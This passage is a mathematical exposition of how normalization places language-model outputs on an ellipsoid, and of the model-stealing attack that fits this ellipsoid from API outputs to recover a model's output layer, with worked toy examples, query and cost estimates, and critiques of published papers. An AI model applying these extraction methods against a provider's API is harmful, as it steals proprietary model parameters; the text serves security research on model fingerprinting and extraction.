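The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ shows why the result is an ellipsoid. Vᵀ rotates or reflects the sphere, leaving it unchanged. Σ stretches it along d perpendicular axes, U maps it into v-dimensional space without changing lengths, and b shifts its center. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are therefore the singular values of M.

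In the original toy model, the ellipse has half-axes of 2.93 and 1.18. The half-axes of 2 and 1 in the toy equation are those of its projection onto the first two coordinates.

The ellipsoid also limits which probabilities the model can produce. Every centered output of the toy model has a length between 1.18 and 2.93, so the model can't make all four tokens equally likely, which would require length 0. The ellipsoid also limits how confident the model can be. The logit gap between tokens 1 and 3 is 4h₁ + h₂, which is at most √17 ≈ 4.12, so token 1 is never more than 62 times as likely as token 3.

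Finlayson and colleagues compare the surface to a comet's orbit, a flat ellipse in three-dimensional space. They call the surface d-dimensional, after the subspace that contains it, but it has d − 1 dimensions, just as the surface of a ball has two.

Without the final normalization, we would get a much weaker constraint. *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* (Ganapavarapu, 2025) bounds the logits using only the normalizations inside the earlier layers. These limit the length of each layer's input, and therefore the length of the vector it adds to the running total. The resulting bound is a sum of ellipsoids, one per layer. Since the paper bounds each layer's contribution by a ball around the origin, the contributions sum to a larger ball, which the output matrix maps to a single solid ellipsoid. The bound allows logits anywhere inside this ellipsoid, so it gives an inequality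 instead of an equation.

A model's outputs don't have to cover its ellipsoid. Every output satisfies the linear equations and the quadratic one, but some solutions of these equations may not correspond to any prompt. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes the possible outputs as the common solutions, but its own experiments include a small network whose outputs don't cover the ellipsoid. The network computes 64-entry hidden states from only 8 numbers. These hidden states spanned 40 dimensions, but nearby ones varied in only 7 or 8 directions, so the outputs occupied a thin, curved part of the ellipsoid.

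### LayerNorm

With LayerNorm, the entries of x̂ also sum to zero, so x̂ lies where the sphere meets a plane through the origin. For d = 3, this is a circle. For example, x = (3, 4, 8) has mean 5. Subtracting it gives (−2, −1, 3), and dividing the result by its length gives x̂ = (−0.535, −0.267, 0.802).

To remove the unused dimension, Finlayson and colleagues rotate the sphere until the all-ones vector points along the first axis. The first entry of every rotated x̂ is then zero, so they drop it. The remaining d − 1 numbers still form a vector of length 1, and the derivation continues as before. The resulting ellipsoid has one fewer dimension than the ellipsoid for an RMSNorm model with the same hidden size.

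Khilar counts LayerNorm's centering as one additional linear equation. The entries of (h − β)/γ, where the division is entry by entry, must sum to zero. With a nonzero β, this equation usually has a constant term, so the outputs can still span d dimensions.

### When centering flattens the ellipsoid

Finlayson and colleagues conclude in an appendix that centered logits lie on an ellipsoid "because C is linear". Linearity isn't enough, because a linear map can flatten a surface. The shadow of a hollow ball, for example, is a filled disk. Carlini and colleagues rely on a similar lemma, that a linear transformation turns an ellipsoid into an ellipsoid. This is true of solid ellipsoids, if flat ones count, but for surfaces the map must be one-to-one. CW must therefore have full column rank, and γ must have no zero entries.

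Suppose the output matrix has the rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The logits are h₁ + h₂, h₂, −h₁ + h₂ and h₂, and their mean is h₂. Centering gives

(h₁, 0, −h₁, 0)

The logits lie on an ellipse, but the centered logits fill a line segment, because h₁ can take any value from −1 to 1. The quadratic equation becomes the inequality a₁² ≤ 1. In a model with d = 3, the sphere would collapse to a filled ellipse in the same way.

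The second column of W is all ones, so centering removes it, and the centered logits don't depend on h₂. W has rank 2, but CW has rank 1. Centering lowers the rank in this way whenever some weighted sum of W's columns equals the all-ones vector. Khilar's conditions for recovering the last layer require full rank only for W. That is enough for the API he assumes, which returns logits, but not for one that returns log-probabilities.

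An exact collapse is very unlikely in a large model, but a near-collapse would also cause problems. If we change the last entry of W from 1 to 1.01, the fourth centered logit becomes 0.0075h₂. The centered logits lie on an ellipse again, but its shorter half-axis is less than 0.01, so rounding the API's output to two decimals would remove nearly all the information about h₂. A large mean row doesn't by itself bring a model closer to collapse, because adding the same vector to every row leaves CW unchanged.

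### Testing whether an output lies on the ellipsoid

Someone who knows W, γ and β can check an output by reversing the steps:

x̂ = ((CW)⁺Cℓ − β) / γ

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution of a set of linear equations. When CW has full column rank, (CW)⁺ equals ((CW)ᵀCW)⁻¹(CW)ᵀ, so (CW)⁺CW is the identity matrix. If the output came from the model, the recovered x̂ has length 1.

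For the toy model, (CW)ᵀCW has the rows (8, 2) and (2, 2). Multiplying (CW)ᵀ by the centered output (1.2, 0.8, −2.0, 0) gives (6.4, 2.8). The hidden state therefore satisfies

8h₁ + 2h₂ = 6.4

2h₁ + 2h₂ = 2.8

and the solution is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

Finlayson and colleagues write the test with W⁺C⁺ in place of (CW)⁺. These generally differ, because the pseudoinverse of a product need not equal the product of the pseudoinverses in reverse order. Since C⁺C = C, their formula fits W instead of CW to the centered logits. For the toy model, this gives the same wrong answer as before, (0.6, −0.133), which has length 0.615, so the test would reject a genuine output.

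We can calculate the error exactly. The centered logits are Wh − mean(z)**1**, so the printed formula gives

W⁺Cℓ = h − mean(z) W⁺**1**

In the toy model, the mean logit is 1.4 and W⁺**1** is (0, 0.667), so the second entry is 0.933 too low. The error vanishes if the mean row of W is zero, which fits the paper's simplifying assumption that the logits are already centered. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since in the paper's experiments the model that produced an output was always the closest to it by several orders of magnitude.

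The length alone isn't a complete test. The pseudoinverse ignores any part of the output perpendicular to the columns of CW, so it also gives (0.6, 0.8) for (1.3, 0.9, −1.9, −0.3), which the toy model can't produce because its fourth centered logit is always 0. A full check therefore also multiplies the recovered hidden state by CW and compares the result with the original output. For a LayerNorm model, it must also confirm that the entries of x̂ sum to zero.

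Deviation from length 1 is measured after undoing the stretch, so rounding errors of a given size move x̂ the most along the shortest axes. In the toy model, an error of 0.1 in the centered logits moves x̂ by 0.085 if it points along the short axis of the ellipse, but by 0.034 if it points along the long one.

The test requires the last layer's parameters, but not the prompt or the rest of the network. Someone without those parameters would first have to estimate the ellipsoid from the model's outputs.

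### How far ε pulls points inside

If m is the average squared entry of x (or its variance, for LayerNorm), the constant ε reduces the length of x̂ from 1 to

√(m / (m + ε))

The output then lies slightly inside the ellipsoid, on the line between the surface and the center. At a length of 0.99, it is one percent of the way from the surface to the center.

Finlayson and colleagues plotted the lengths for their two models, both with ε = 10⁻⁵. The plot runs from 0.988 to 1 for the smaller model, with d = 64, and from 0.999985 to 1 for the larger one, Llama 3 8B.

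The effect of ε depends on the size of the entries before normalization. The formula doesn't contain d, so ε doesn't necessarily have less effect in larger models. A length of 0.988 corresponds to an average squared entry of about 0.0004, and a length of 0.999985 to about 0.33. Llama's lengths are closer to 1 because its entries are larger, which may not be true of every large model. For Llama 3 8B, a tolerance of 0.00002 in the membership test would cover the effect of ε, but rounding error would require a larger one.

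Finlayson and colleagues expect that storing a model's weights at lower precision will not affect the ellipsoid, because developers generally leave the output matrix W at full precision. Lower precision in the earlier layers changes x, but the final normalization puts the changed vector back on the same sphere. If a developer did compress W, the compressed matrix would define its own, slightly different ellipsoid.

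### Temperature

A temperature T divides every logit by T, which scales the ellipsoid about the origin by 1/T. At T = 0.5, the first toy prompt gives (2.4, 1.6, −4.0, 0), the output that the model can't produce at T = 1. The membership test recovers (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

According to Finlayson and colleagues, a constant temperature leaves all outputs at exactly the same distance from the original ellipsoid, so a verifier can still recognize the model. This is true only if β = 0. In general, the test returns

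x̂/T + (1/T − 1) β/γ

With β = 0, the length is 1/T for every prompt. Otherwise the second term adds the same vector to every result, which lengthens some and shortens others. For example, with β = (0, 0.5), γ = (1, 1) and T = 0.5, the length is 2.42 for x̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and 1.63 for x̂ = (0.6, −0.8). The claim therefore holds for open RMSNorm models, which have no shift, but not for LayerNorm models, which usually have one.

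If the verifier knows T, multiplying the centered log-probabilities by T puts them back on the original ellipsoid. The test is much weaker if T is unknown. When β = 0, we can rescale any nonzero vector in the output subspace to land on the ellipsoid, so a single output passes at some temperature no matter where it came from. The verifier then needs at least two outputs generated at the same temperature to check whether their recovered lengths agree.

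### Truncated lists

An API that returns only the top K log-probabilities omits most of the coordinates. The test still works if we have at least d + 1 tokens whose rows of W are sufficiently independent and we center over only those tokens. With fewer tokens, or when CW lacks full rank, the surface becomes a filled region.

Suppose we see only tokens 1 and 2 of the toy model. The difference between their logits is 2h₁ − h₂, which can take any value between −√5 and √5, or about ±2.24. A difference of 3 would prove that the output came from another model. The first prompt gives 0.4, which is well inside the range but doesn't prove that the output came from the toy model. Finlayson and colleagues likewise note that, for lists shorter than d, an output outside the projected ellipsoid rules the model out, but one inside doesn't confirm it.

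For real APIs, even ruling out a model this way is difficult. With K = 20 and d = 8,192, the list's 19 independent differences give the hidden state's components in only 19 directions. If x̂ pointed in a random direction, its projection onto them would have a typical length of √(19/8,192), or about 0.05, whereas the boundary is at 1. Real hidden states aren't random, and the most likely tokens are those whose rows match the hidden state best, so the true length is probably higher. Still, most genuine outputs should lie deep inside the region, where many outputs of other models could also lie.

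### Capped logits

Gemma 2 soft-caps its logits with 30·tanh(z/30), which distorts the ellipsoid. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that Gemma 2 also caps attention scores at 50. This second cap does not affect the ellipsoid because it acts before the final normalization.

Google dropped the final cap and then apparently brought it back. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* sets it to "None" for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. A copy of a Gemma 4 configuration file on Hugging Face sets it to 30 again. The copy isn't from Google, but its hidden size of 5,376 fits Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Multiplying that size by the vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives the 1.41 billion embedding parameters that the report lists for the largest version. Other developers have adopted the cap too, including Essential AI, whose rnj-1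 configuration on Hugging Face also sets it to 30.

With a cap of 30, raw logits of 10 and 0 become 9.6 and 0, while raw logits of 42 and 32 become 26.6 and 23.6. Both pairs start 10 apart, but the second ends only 2.9 apart. Logits this large occur in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined Gemma 2 on 57 tasks with two possible answers, at hidden states halfway between those of paired prompts. The answers' raw logits had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or 42.

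In the toy model, a cap of 3 changes the logits from 2.6, 2.2, −0.6 and 1.4 to 2.099, 1.875, −0.592 and 1.307. Centering then gives (0.927, 0.703, −1.764, 0.134). The fourth entry is no longer 0, so the output is outside the flat subspace. It is also off the ellipse, since (a₁/2)² + a₂² is now 0.71 instead of 1. The cap therefore breaks both the linear and quadratic constraints, and an attacker who counts dimensions would generally find more than d.

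The inverse function can undo the cap, but only if we know the capped logits themselves:

zᵢ = 3·artanh((ℓᵢ + L′)/3)

Here L′, which softmax removed, is the log normalizer of the capped logits. Centering doesn't help, because tanh does not commute with adding a constant. Applying the inverse to the centered values gives 0.96 and 0.72 for tokens 1 and 2, which are 0.24 apart instead of 0.4.

A verifier who knows W can find L′ by trial and error. The toy log-probabilities are −0.842, −1.065, −3.533 and −1.634. If the verifier guesses L′ = 2.5, the inverse gives logits of 1.87, 1.56, −1.08 and 0.89. The third and fourth rows of W then require h₁ = 1.08 and h₂ = −0.19, but those values would make the first logit 3.04 instead of 1.87. The correct value, L′ = 2.941, gives the original logits, which fit all four rows. In a large model, v equations constrain only d + 1 unknowns, so a wrong guess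 should be easy to recognize. After recovering the uncentered logits, including their mean, the verifier can test the length of x̂ directly.

Someone without W would have to find a separate constant for each output so that the uncapped outputs all fit into d dimensions together. Finlayson and colleagues discuss temperature, truncation and quantization, but not capping. They state that the outputs of virtually all modern language models lie on an ellipsoid because the models end with a normalization layer. Gemma 2 has this layer, but its outputs lie on a different curved surface.

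## Fitting the ellipsoid and recovering the output layer

An attacker who doesn't know the output matrix can still find the ellipsoid by fitting one to the model's outputs. The fit reveals more about the last layer than the linear constraints do, but it takes far more outputs and computation.

### One linear equation per output

The linear constraints let the attacker describe each centered output with d coordinates, x₁ to x_d. In these coordinates, any ellipsoid that doesn't pass through the origin has an equation of the form

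Σ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ Pᵢxᵢ = 1

where the first sum runs over all pairs with i ≤ j. The equation is quadratic in the coordinates, but the attacker knows those. The unknowns are the coefficients Qᵢⱼ and Pᵢ, and the equation is linear in them, so each output supplies one linear equation. With d(d + 1)/2 coefficients Qᵢⱼ and d coefficients Pᵢ, it takes d(d + 3)/2 outputs to determine the surface. They must be in general position, which here means that their equations are independent.

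The toy model has d = 2, so the fit needs five outputs. We use the centered logits of tokens 1 and 2 as the coordinates x and y, and write the unknown curve as q₁x² + q₂xy + q₃y² + p₁x + p₂y = 1.

| Output (x, y) | Equation |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4q₁ + 2p₁ = 1 |
| (−2, 0) | 4q₁ − 2p₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | q₃ + p₂ = 1 |
| (1.2, 0.8) | 1.44q₁ + 0.96q₂ + 0.64q₃ + 1.2p₁ + 0.8p₂ = 1 |
| (1.6, −0.6) | 2.56q₁ − 0.96q₂ + 0.36q₃ + 1.6p₁ − 0.6p₂ = 1 |

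The top two equations give q₁ = 1/4 and p₁ = 0. Adding the bottom two cancels q₂ and leaves q₃ + 0.2p₂ = 1. Together with q₃ + p₂ = 1, this gives p₂ = 0 and q₃ = 1, and then q₂ = 0. The only solution is

x²/4 + y² = 1

which is the ellipse of the toy model.

Four outputs would not be enough, because the points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) all satisfy x²/4 + q₂xy + y² = 1 for any value of q₂. The curve is an ellipse if |q₂| < 1 and a hyperbola if |q₂| > 1.

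Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue that in the worst case an attacker needs on the order of d² outputs even to find one new point on the surface. With substantially fewer, for any other point there is an ellipsoid that passes through all the known outputs but not through that point. Models without a shift β require fewer outputs to determine the ellipsoid. Their ellipsoids are centered on the origin, so if an output lies on the surface, its negative does too. The coefficients Pᵢ are then zero, and d(d + 1)/2 outputs determine the rest. This reduces the number of outputs from five to three in the toy model, but for d = 4,096 it saves only 4,096 out of 8.4 million.

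### From outputs to the output matrix

Carlini and colleagues first described the fit in an appendix. Finlayson and colleagues turned it into a slightly different algorithm, which starts by centering the outputs and finding d from their rank.

The attacker next reduces each output to d coordinates, most simply by keeping the centered logits of the first d tokens. From d full outputs, the attacker can compute a v × d matrix A⁻ that restores the other centered logits from these. In the toy model, A⁻ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), because the third centered logit is always minus the sum of the first two and the fourth is always 0. Carlini and colleagues instead use d perpendicular directions from the singular value decomposition, a choice that doesn't depend on which tokens come first.

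The attacker then solves for the coefficients and rewrites the equation to show the ellipsoid's center b and shape E:

(x − b)ᵀE(x − b) = 1

Let Q be the symmetric matrix of the quadratic coefficients, with each mixed coefficient split equally between its two entries. Expanding the ellipsoid equation and comparing terms gives b = −½Q⁻¹P and E = Q/(1 + bᵀQb). The appendix by Finlayson and colleagues has 0 instead of 1 on the right side of the ellipsoid equation, which must be a misprint, since only the point x = b would then satisfy it.

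The toy variant with γ = (2, 1) and β = (0, 0.5) illustrates the conversion. Fitting an ellipse to its outputs gives x²/12 + 4y²/3 − 4y/3 = 1. The formulas then give b = (0, 0.5) and a diagonal E with entries 1/16 and 1, which match the variant's ellipse, (x/4)² + (y − 0.5)² = 1.

To get from E to the output layer, recall that M is the matrix CW with γ multiplied into its columns. Let F be the d rows of M that belong to the chosen tokens, so that x = Fx̂ + b. Since x̂ = F⁻¹(x − b) has length 1,

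E⁻¹ = FFᵀ

If the singular value decomposition of F is UΣVᵀ, then E⁻¹ = UΣ²Uᵀ. The attacker can therefore compute the stretch Σ and the rotation U, but V has dropped out. Multiplying by A⁻ maps the result back to the full vocabulary:

A⁻UΣ = MV

In the original toy model, E⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the stretch factors are 2 and 1. Multiplying the columns of A⁻ by these factors gives the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0). The result equals CW only because V is the identity matrix here.

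LayerNorm requires extra steps because its ellipsoid has one fewer dimension and usually lies in a plane that does not pass through the origin. The attacker subtracts one output from all the others, so that the plane passes through the origin, and then drops one coordinate. After fitting the ellipsoid in d − 1 dimensions, the attacker adds the shift back.

### From an invertible matrix to an orthogonal one

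The linear constraints left the attacker with CWG, where G could be any invertible matrix. The ellipsoid rules out every G that doesn't preserve lengths.

Multiplying the toy CW by the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) gives a matrix with rows (1.2, −1.6), (0.8, 0.6), (−2, 1) and (0, 0). This matrix produces the first prompt's output, (1.2, 0.8, −2.0, 0), from the hidden state (1, 0), which has length 1. The hidden states for all the other prompts also have length 1, so the rotated matrix is as good a candidate as the original.

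If we instead double the first column of CW, the rows become (4, 0), (0, 1), (−4, −1) and (0, 0). The first prompt's hidden state would then have to be (0.3, 0.8), which has length 0.854, while the prompt with hidden state (0, 1) would still have length 1. A normalization layer that fixes the length could not produce both, so the fit excludes this matrix.

The linear constraints leave undetermined an invertible d × d matrix, which has d² free entries. The ellipsoid restricts it to an orthogonal matrix, which has d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, this cuts the number of unknowns by about half, from 67.1 million to 33.6 million.

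The attacker recovers W up to an orthogonal transformation, except that the mean row is missing and the fit can't separate the scale γ from the columns of W. Papers describe this as recovering W up to an orthogonal transformation, and Carlini and colleagues count γ as part of W.

Their proof that only an orthogonal matrix remains also assumes too little. They require only that the hidden states don't all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The linear map that keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) shows why this isn't enough. It preserves the lengths of these two vectors, which span the plane, but it isn't orthogonal, since it sends (0.6, 0.8) to a vector of length 1.26. The proof needs Khilar's condition that the equations for the coefficients have full rank.

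### Why more queries can't remove the rotation

For any transformer, Carlini and colleagues construct a second one with a different output matrix but identical outputs for every prompt, so no one can distinguish the two by querying them.

A transformer keeps a running vector of d numbers. Each layer reads this vector through an input matrix and adds its own result to it. We assume for now that the model has no normalization layers. If we multiply everything added to the running vector by an invertible matrix S, the running vector is also multiplied by S. Multiplying each layer's input matrix by S⁻¹ on the right cancels this change within the layers, and replacing W with WS⁻¹ cancels it at the output, so the logits stay the same.

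Normalization spoils this argument for most choices of S, because Sx and x generally have different lengths. If S is orthogonal, the lengths are equal, and normalizing Sx gives Sx̂. The scale γ is still an obstacle, because it multiplies individual entries and S mixes them. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal, and let B be a layer's input matrix. Replacing B with BΓSᵀΓ⁻¹ solves the problem, since the layer then computes

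BΓSᵀΓ⁻¹ · ΓSx̂ = BΓx̂

as it did before. A similar change takes care of β. The constant ε makes no difference, because the denominator depends on x only through its length.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so S must map the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. S therefore has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 degrees of freedom instead of d(d − 1)/2.

The proof covers only what an attacker can learn from outputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only certain values. Infinitely many rotated copies of W would give the same outputs, but only one would have entries that all fall on allowed values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works, though particular cases may be easier. The idea also requires that the provider store the last matrix this way, and according to Finlayson and colleagues most don't.

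### When an ordinary fit fails

Solving the linear equations gives the best-fitting quadric (a surface defined by a quadratic equation). If the data lie exactly on an ellipsoid, the fit recovers that ellipsoid. Noise can make the best fit another quadric, such as a hyperboloid. E is then not positive definite, and the factorization into stretch and rotation fails because it would need the square root of a negative number.

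The risk is greatest along directions in which the outputs vary little compared with the length of the axis. Suppose the toy attacker already knows that the ellipse has the form q₁x² + q₃y² = 1 and sees only two outputs, (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.995). The first gives q₃ = 1, and the second gives the correct value, q₁ = 0.25. If an error of 0.01 turns 0.995 into 1.005, the second output instead gives q₁ = −0.25, and the curve is a hyperbola.

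Finlayson and colleagues had this problem with small models, where the constant ε moves the outputs off the surface by varying amounts. They switched to an ellipsoid-specific method, which searches only among ellipsoids. The method, published by Ying, Yang and Zha in 2012, uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that can require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Such a method always returns an ellipsoid, though it may be the wrong one. With the faulty point above, it could return a very long ellipse instead of a hyperbola.

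Ellipsoid fitting has the same difficulty outside language models. *A Bayesian Approach Toward Robust Multidimensional Ellipsoid-Specific Fitting* (2024) compares two established methods with constraints adapted to higher dimensions and notes that both can still return surfaces that aren't ellipsoids.

### Experiments on small models

Carlini and colleagues released a notebook that recovers the output matrix of Pythia-14M up to an orthogonal matrix. They present it as evidence that the method works even though real models violate some of its assumptions, such as the assumption that ε is negligible. Their paper gives no error figures for this recovery.

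Finlayson and colleagues first recovered the parameters of a randomly initialized model without ε, with errors below 10⁻¹⁵, about the precision of the computer's arithmetic. They then turned to a trained model with 1 million parameters, d = 64 and LayerNorm, using outputs for text from the Pile, a public dataset. Fitting this model's 63-dimensional ellipsoid requires at least 2,079 outputs.

The recovered half-axes, center and axis directions closely matched the true ones. The half-axes came out slightly too short, as we would expect when ε pulls the points inside the ellipsoid. Using more outputs reduced the error until the part due to ε dominated. At around 40,000 outputs, the mean squared error was 0.016 for the half-axes and 0.146 for the center. The center was therefore typically off by about 0.4 per coordinate, which isn't negligible when the true coordinates range from roughly −4 to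 2.

They also plot a rotation error of 0.312, but it is unclear what this number measures. The formula in the text is the trace of UᵀU*, where U* is the true rotation. For a perfect match, the trace would equal the number of dimensions instead of zero.

No published experiment has fitted the ellipsoid of a commercial model. Both successful tests used models with a tiny fraction of the parameters of any commercial one.

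### How many queries it takes

Fitting the ellipsoid requires 131,840 outputs for a model with RMSNorm and d = 512, and 8,394,752 for one with d = 4,096. Recovering the output matrix up to multiplication by an invertible matrix takes only d outputs, or slightly more in practice.

Each output also takes many queries when the API reveals only a few log-probabilities at a time. The attacker can use the first d full outputs to fill in missing log-probabilities in later ones, but when d = 4,096, each later output still takes about 1,000 queries, for a total of 8.6 billion. Collecting the first 4,096 full outputs for a vocabulary of 100,000 adds only about 100 million queries.

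The total grows roughly as d³, since there are about d²/2 outputs with d log-probabilities each. Finlayson and colleagues add a factor of log d because the attacker runs out of short prompts and needs longer ones. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens provides only 100,000 one-token prompts, so 8.4 million outputs require two-token prompts. There are 10 billion of these, enough for any current model, so the extra factor hardly matters.

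Their price estimates use OpenAI's prices from September 16, 2025.

| Model | Hidden size used | Outputs | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering babbage-002's output matrix up to an invertible matrix costs $12. Recovering it up to an orthogonal matrix is almost 90 times as expensive.

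The figure for gpt-3.5-turbo assumes a hidden size of 4,650, the upper limit. If the true size is 4,096, as Finlayson and colleagues guessed in 2024, the cost falls by about a third, to $103,000. The last row is hypothetical, because anyone can download Llama 3's weights. It gives the cost for a closed model of the same width at GPT-4 Turbo prices.

All three rows use the LayerNorm count, (d − 1)(d + 2)/2. But Llama 3 uses RMSNorm, so its ellipsoid has one more dimension and requires 33,566,720 outputs. That is only 8,193 more, which adds about $4,000 to the cost.

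A more serious problem is that the estimates assume the API reveals the log-probability of any token the attacker chooses. Since OpenAI changed the logit bias in 2024, an attacker has had to rely on which token the model picks, which takes about 15 times as many queries. The price could therefore be much higher than the table's estimate, even for babbage-002.

### Computing time

Solving N linear equations in N unknowns by the usual methods takes on the order of N³ operations. Here N is about d²/2, so the time grows as d⁶, and doubling the hidden size d multiplies it by 64.

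Finlayson and colleagues timed an ellipsoid-specific fit on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to larger models. They estimated that the fit would take 4 years for babbage-002, 254 years for a Llama model with d = 4,096 and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B. They warn that these extrapolations are meant only to give intuition.

The figure for babbage-002 looks wrong. Scaling down from 254 years with the sixth power of the hidden size d gives 4 years at d = 2,048, the hidden size of the older babbage model. At babbage-002's actual size of 1,536, the same scaling gives about eight and a half months.

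The longer times also reflect the program and the hardware more than the problem. For d = 4,096, solving the equations directly takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ per second, so they could in principle finish in minutes. Storing the equations is harder. A table of 8.4 million by 8.4 million numbers takes 564 terabytes at eight bytes each, which explains why Finlayson and colleagues couldn't speed up the fit with graphics processors. For d = 8,192, the direct solution would take about 7 hours at 10¹⁸ operations per second and need 9 petabytes of memory.

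This calculation covers the ordinary fit, which may not return an ellipsoid if the data are noisy. It also assumes the machine's peak speed, and real programs run well below that. Still, an attacker with access to such a machine would probably find it harder to collect billions of answers from an API than to process them.

### Faster fitting methods

Faster matrix multiplication also speeds up solving linear equations. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, give the best known time for finding the ellipsoid as d^(2ω), where ω is the exponent for multiplying two matrices. In theory ω lies between 2 and 3, but for practical algorithms it is not much less than 3. Strassen's algorithm, with an exponent of about 2.81, would reduce the time from d⁶ to about d^5.6. Even an ideal method with ω = 2 would take time proportional to d⁴.

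Iterative solvers, which start from a guess and improve it step by step, might do better. They don't need to store the large table, because they can compute xᵀQx for each output directly from its d coordinates. One pass over all the outputs takes on the order of d⁴ operations. The number of passes depends on how evenly the hidden states spread over the sphere, and could be very large if a few directions barely vary. Finlayson and colleagues report that approximate methods ruined the accuracy of their fits, but they don't specify which ones they tried. The d⁶ estimate therefore applies to the methods tested so far, and a better algorithm could need fewer operations.

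Most research on ellipsoid fitting has dealt with far fewer dimensions. *Ellipsoid fitting with the Cayley transform* (2023) introduces an ellipsoid-specific method that works in any number of dimensions, and says that many existing methods don't apply beyond three. The Bayesian method from 2024 takes less than a quarter of a second, but its tests stop at 12 dimensions.

The newest method, in Dahan and Werman's *Ellipsoids from Tangents* (2026), fits ellipsoids to points whose tangent planes are also known. Each point then gives d equations instead of one. The fit needs d + 1 points that don't all lie in one plane. With d points or fewer, some plane passes through all of them, and adding any multiple of the square of that plane's equation to the ellipsoid's equation gives a different surface with the same points and tangent planes. Dahan and Werman state that three points are enough in three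 dimensions, which agrees with dividing the number of unknown coefficients by d to get about (d + 3)/2. That count is too low because equations from different points partly repeat one another. For d = 4,096, the method would still need only 4,097 points, instead of the 8.4 million needed without tangent planes. In tests on synthetic ellipsoids with 15 to 20 dimensions, it recovered every parameter to within the chosen tolerance 92 percent of the time.

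An API doesn't return tangent planes, so an attacker would have to estimate each one from d outputs close together on the surface. Estimating d + 1 planes would take d(d + 1) outputs, about twice as many as an ordinary fit needs. Close outputs are also hard to produce, because prompts consist of whole tokens and the attacker can't change them by arbitrarily small amounts. The computing time would still grow as d⁶, since the number of unknown coefficients is the same.

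### How errors affect the fit

In June 2026, Khilar, an independent researcher, examined the attack using the vocabulary of exterior differential systems, a branch of geometry that studies surfaces through the equations they satisfy. Khilar says this vocabulary organizes known results and doesn't lead to a stronger attack.

A direction v is tangent to a centered ellipsoid at the point z when zᵀÂv = 0, where Â is the matrix of the ellipsoid's equation. In the toy model, Â is diagonal, with entries 1/4 and 1. The direction (1.6, −0.6) is tangent to the ellipse at (1.2, 0.8), because 1.2 × 1.6/4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Each known tangent direction gives one linear equation in the entries of Â. Dahan and Werman use the same fact.

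Khilar's experiments are more informative about how fragile the fit is. They use an artificial model with d = 64 whose API returns full logits. Without noise, the recovered matrix matched the true one to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the best rotation. Allowing any invertible matrix instead of a rotation didn't improve the match, so the ellipsoid had determined everything except the rotation. Khilar then added random noise to every logit.

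| Standard deviation of the noise | Size of the drop after the 64th singular value | RMS error of W after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 2,490 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The estimated hidden size was 64 in every case, even when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. An attacker who only wants the hidden size can therefore tolerate much noisier data than one who wants the output layer.

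These results may be too favorable for real models. An artificial model's hidden states can cover the sphere evenly, but GPT-2 Small barely uses some directions, which would make some coefficients very sensitive to noise. The number of coefficients also grows from about 2,000 at d = 64 to more than 8 million at d = 4,096, and no one has measured the error at that scale.

### Beneath the last layer

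After a successful fit, the attacker can convert every output into its normalized hidden state, up to a single rotation shared by all of them. Khilar asks what can be learned from these hidden states about the layer that produced them.

The attack can succeed without revealing how many independent quantities a layer carries. In Khilar's small network, the hidden states depend on only 8 numbers but span 40 dimensions. The 820 equations for the ellipsoid's coefficients were still independent, and the attack's result showed nothing unusual. The bottleneck was visible only in the small number of directions in which neighboring hidden states varied. Counting these directions in a comparison model without the bottleneck gave 62, close to the 63 of a full sphere. An attacker could therefore use this count to detect a narrow layer that neither the rank nor the ellipsoid reveals.

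The weights of that layer are much harder to recover. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function in each of 32 neurons, and adds the result back to the input. The inputs vary in only 8 of 64 directions, so changing what W₁ does in the other 56 leaves every output the same. This hides 32 × 56 = 1,792 of W₁'s 2,048 parameters, or 87.5 percent. Even the number of neurons is uncertain, because two additional neurons that cancel each other out would not change the outputs.

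Khilar concludes that the attack stops at the last layer because the outputs don't contain the missing information, so a cleverer algorithm wouldn't help. The evidence doesn't establish this for most real models. The 87.5 percent figure follows from the choice of 8 directions out of 64. If the inputs varied in all 64, this argument wouldn't show that any information is hidden. Khilar also analyzes only the set of possible hidden states, but a real attacker chooses the prompts and knows which output belongs to which prompt. That information could resolve some ambiguities, such as how the network's 8 starting numbers map to its inputs.

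Other ambiguities would remain in any model, since reordering the neurons of a layer never changes the model's output. But an attacker could use any of the reorderings equally well, so they don't protect the model. Khilar leaves open whether an impossibility theorem holds for realistic architectures. Recovering deeper layers of a real transformer could be difficult because information is missing, because there is no good algorithm, or both.

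## Identifying a model by its ellipsoid

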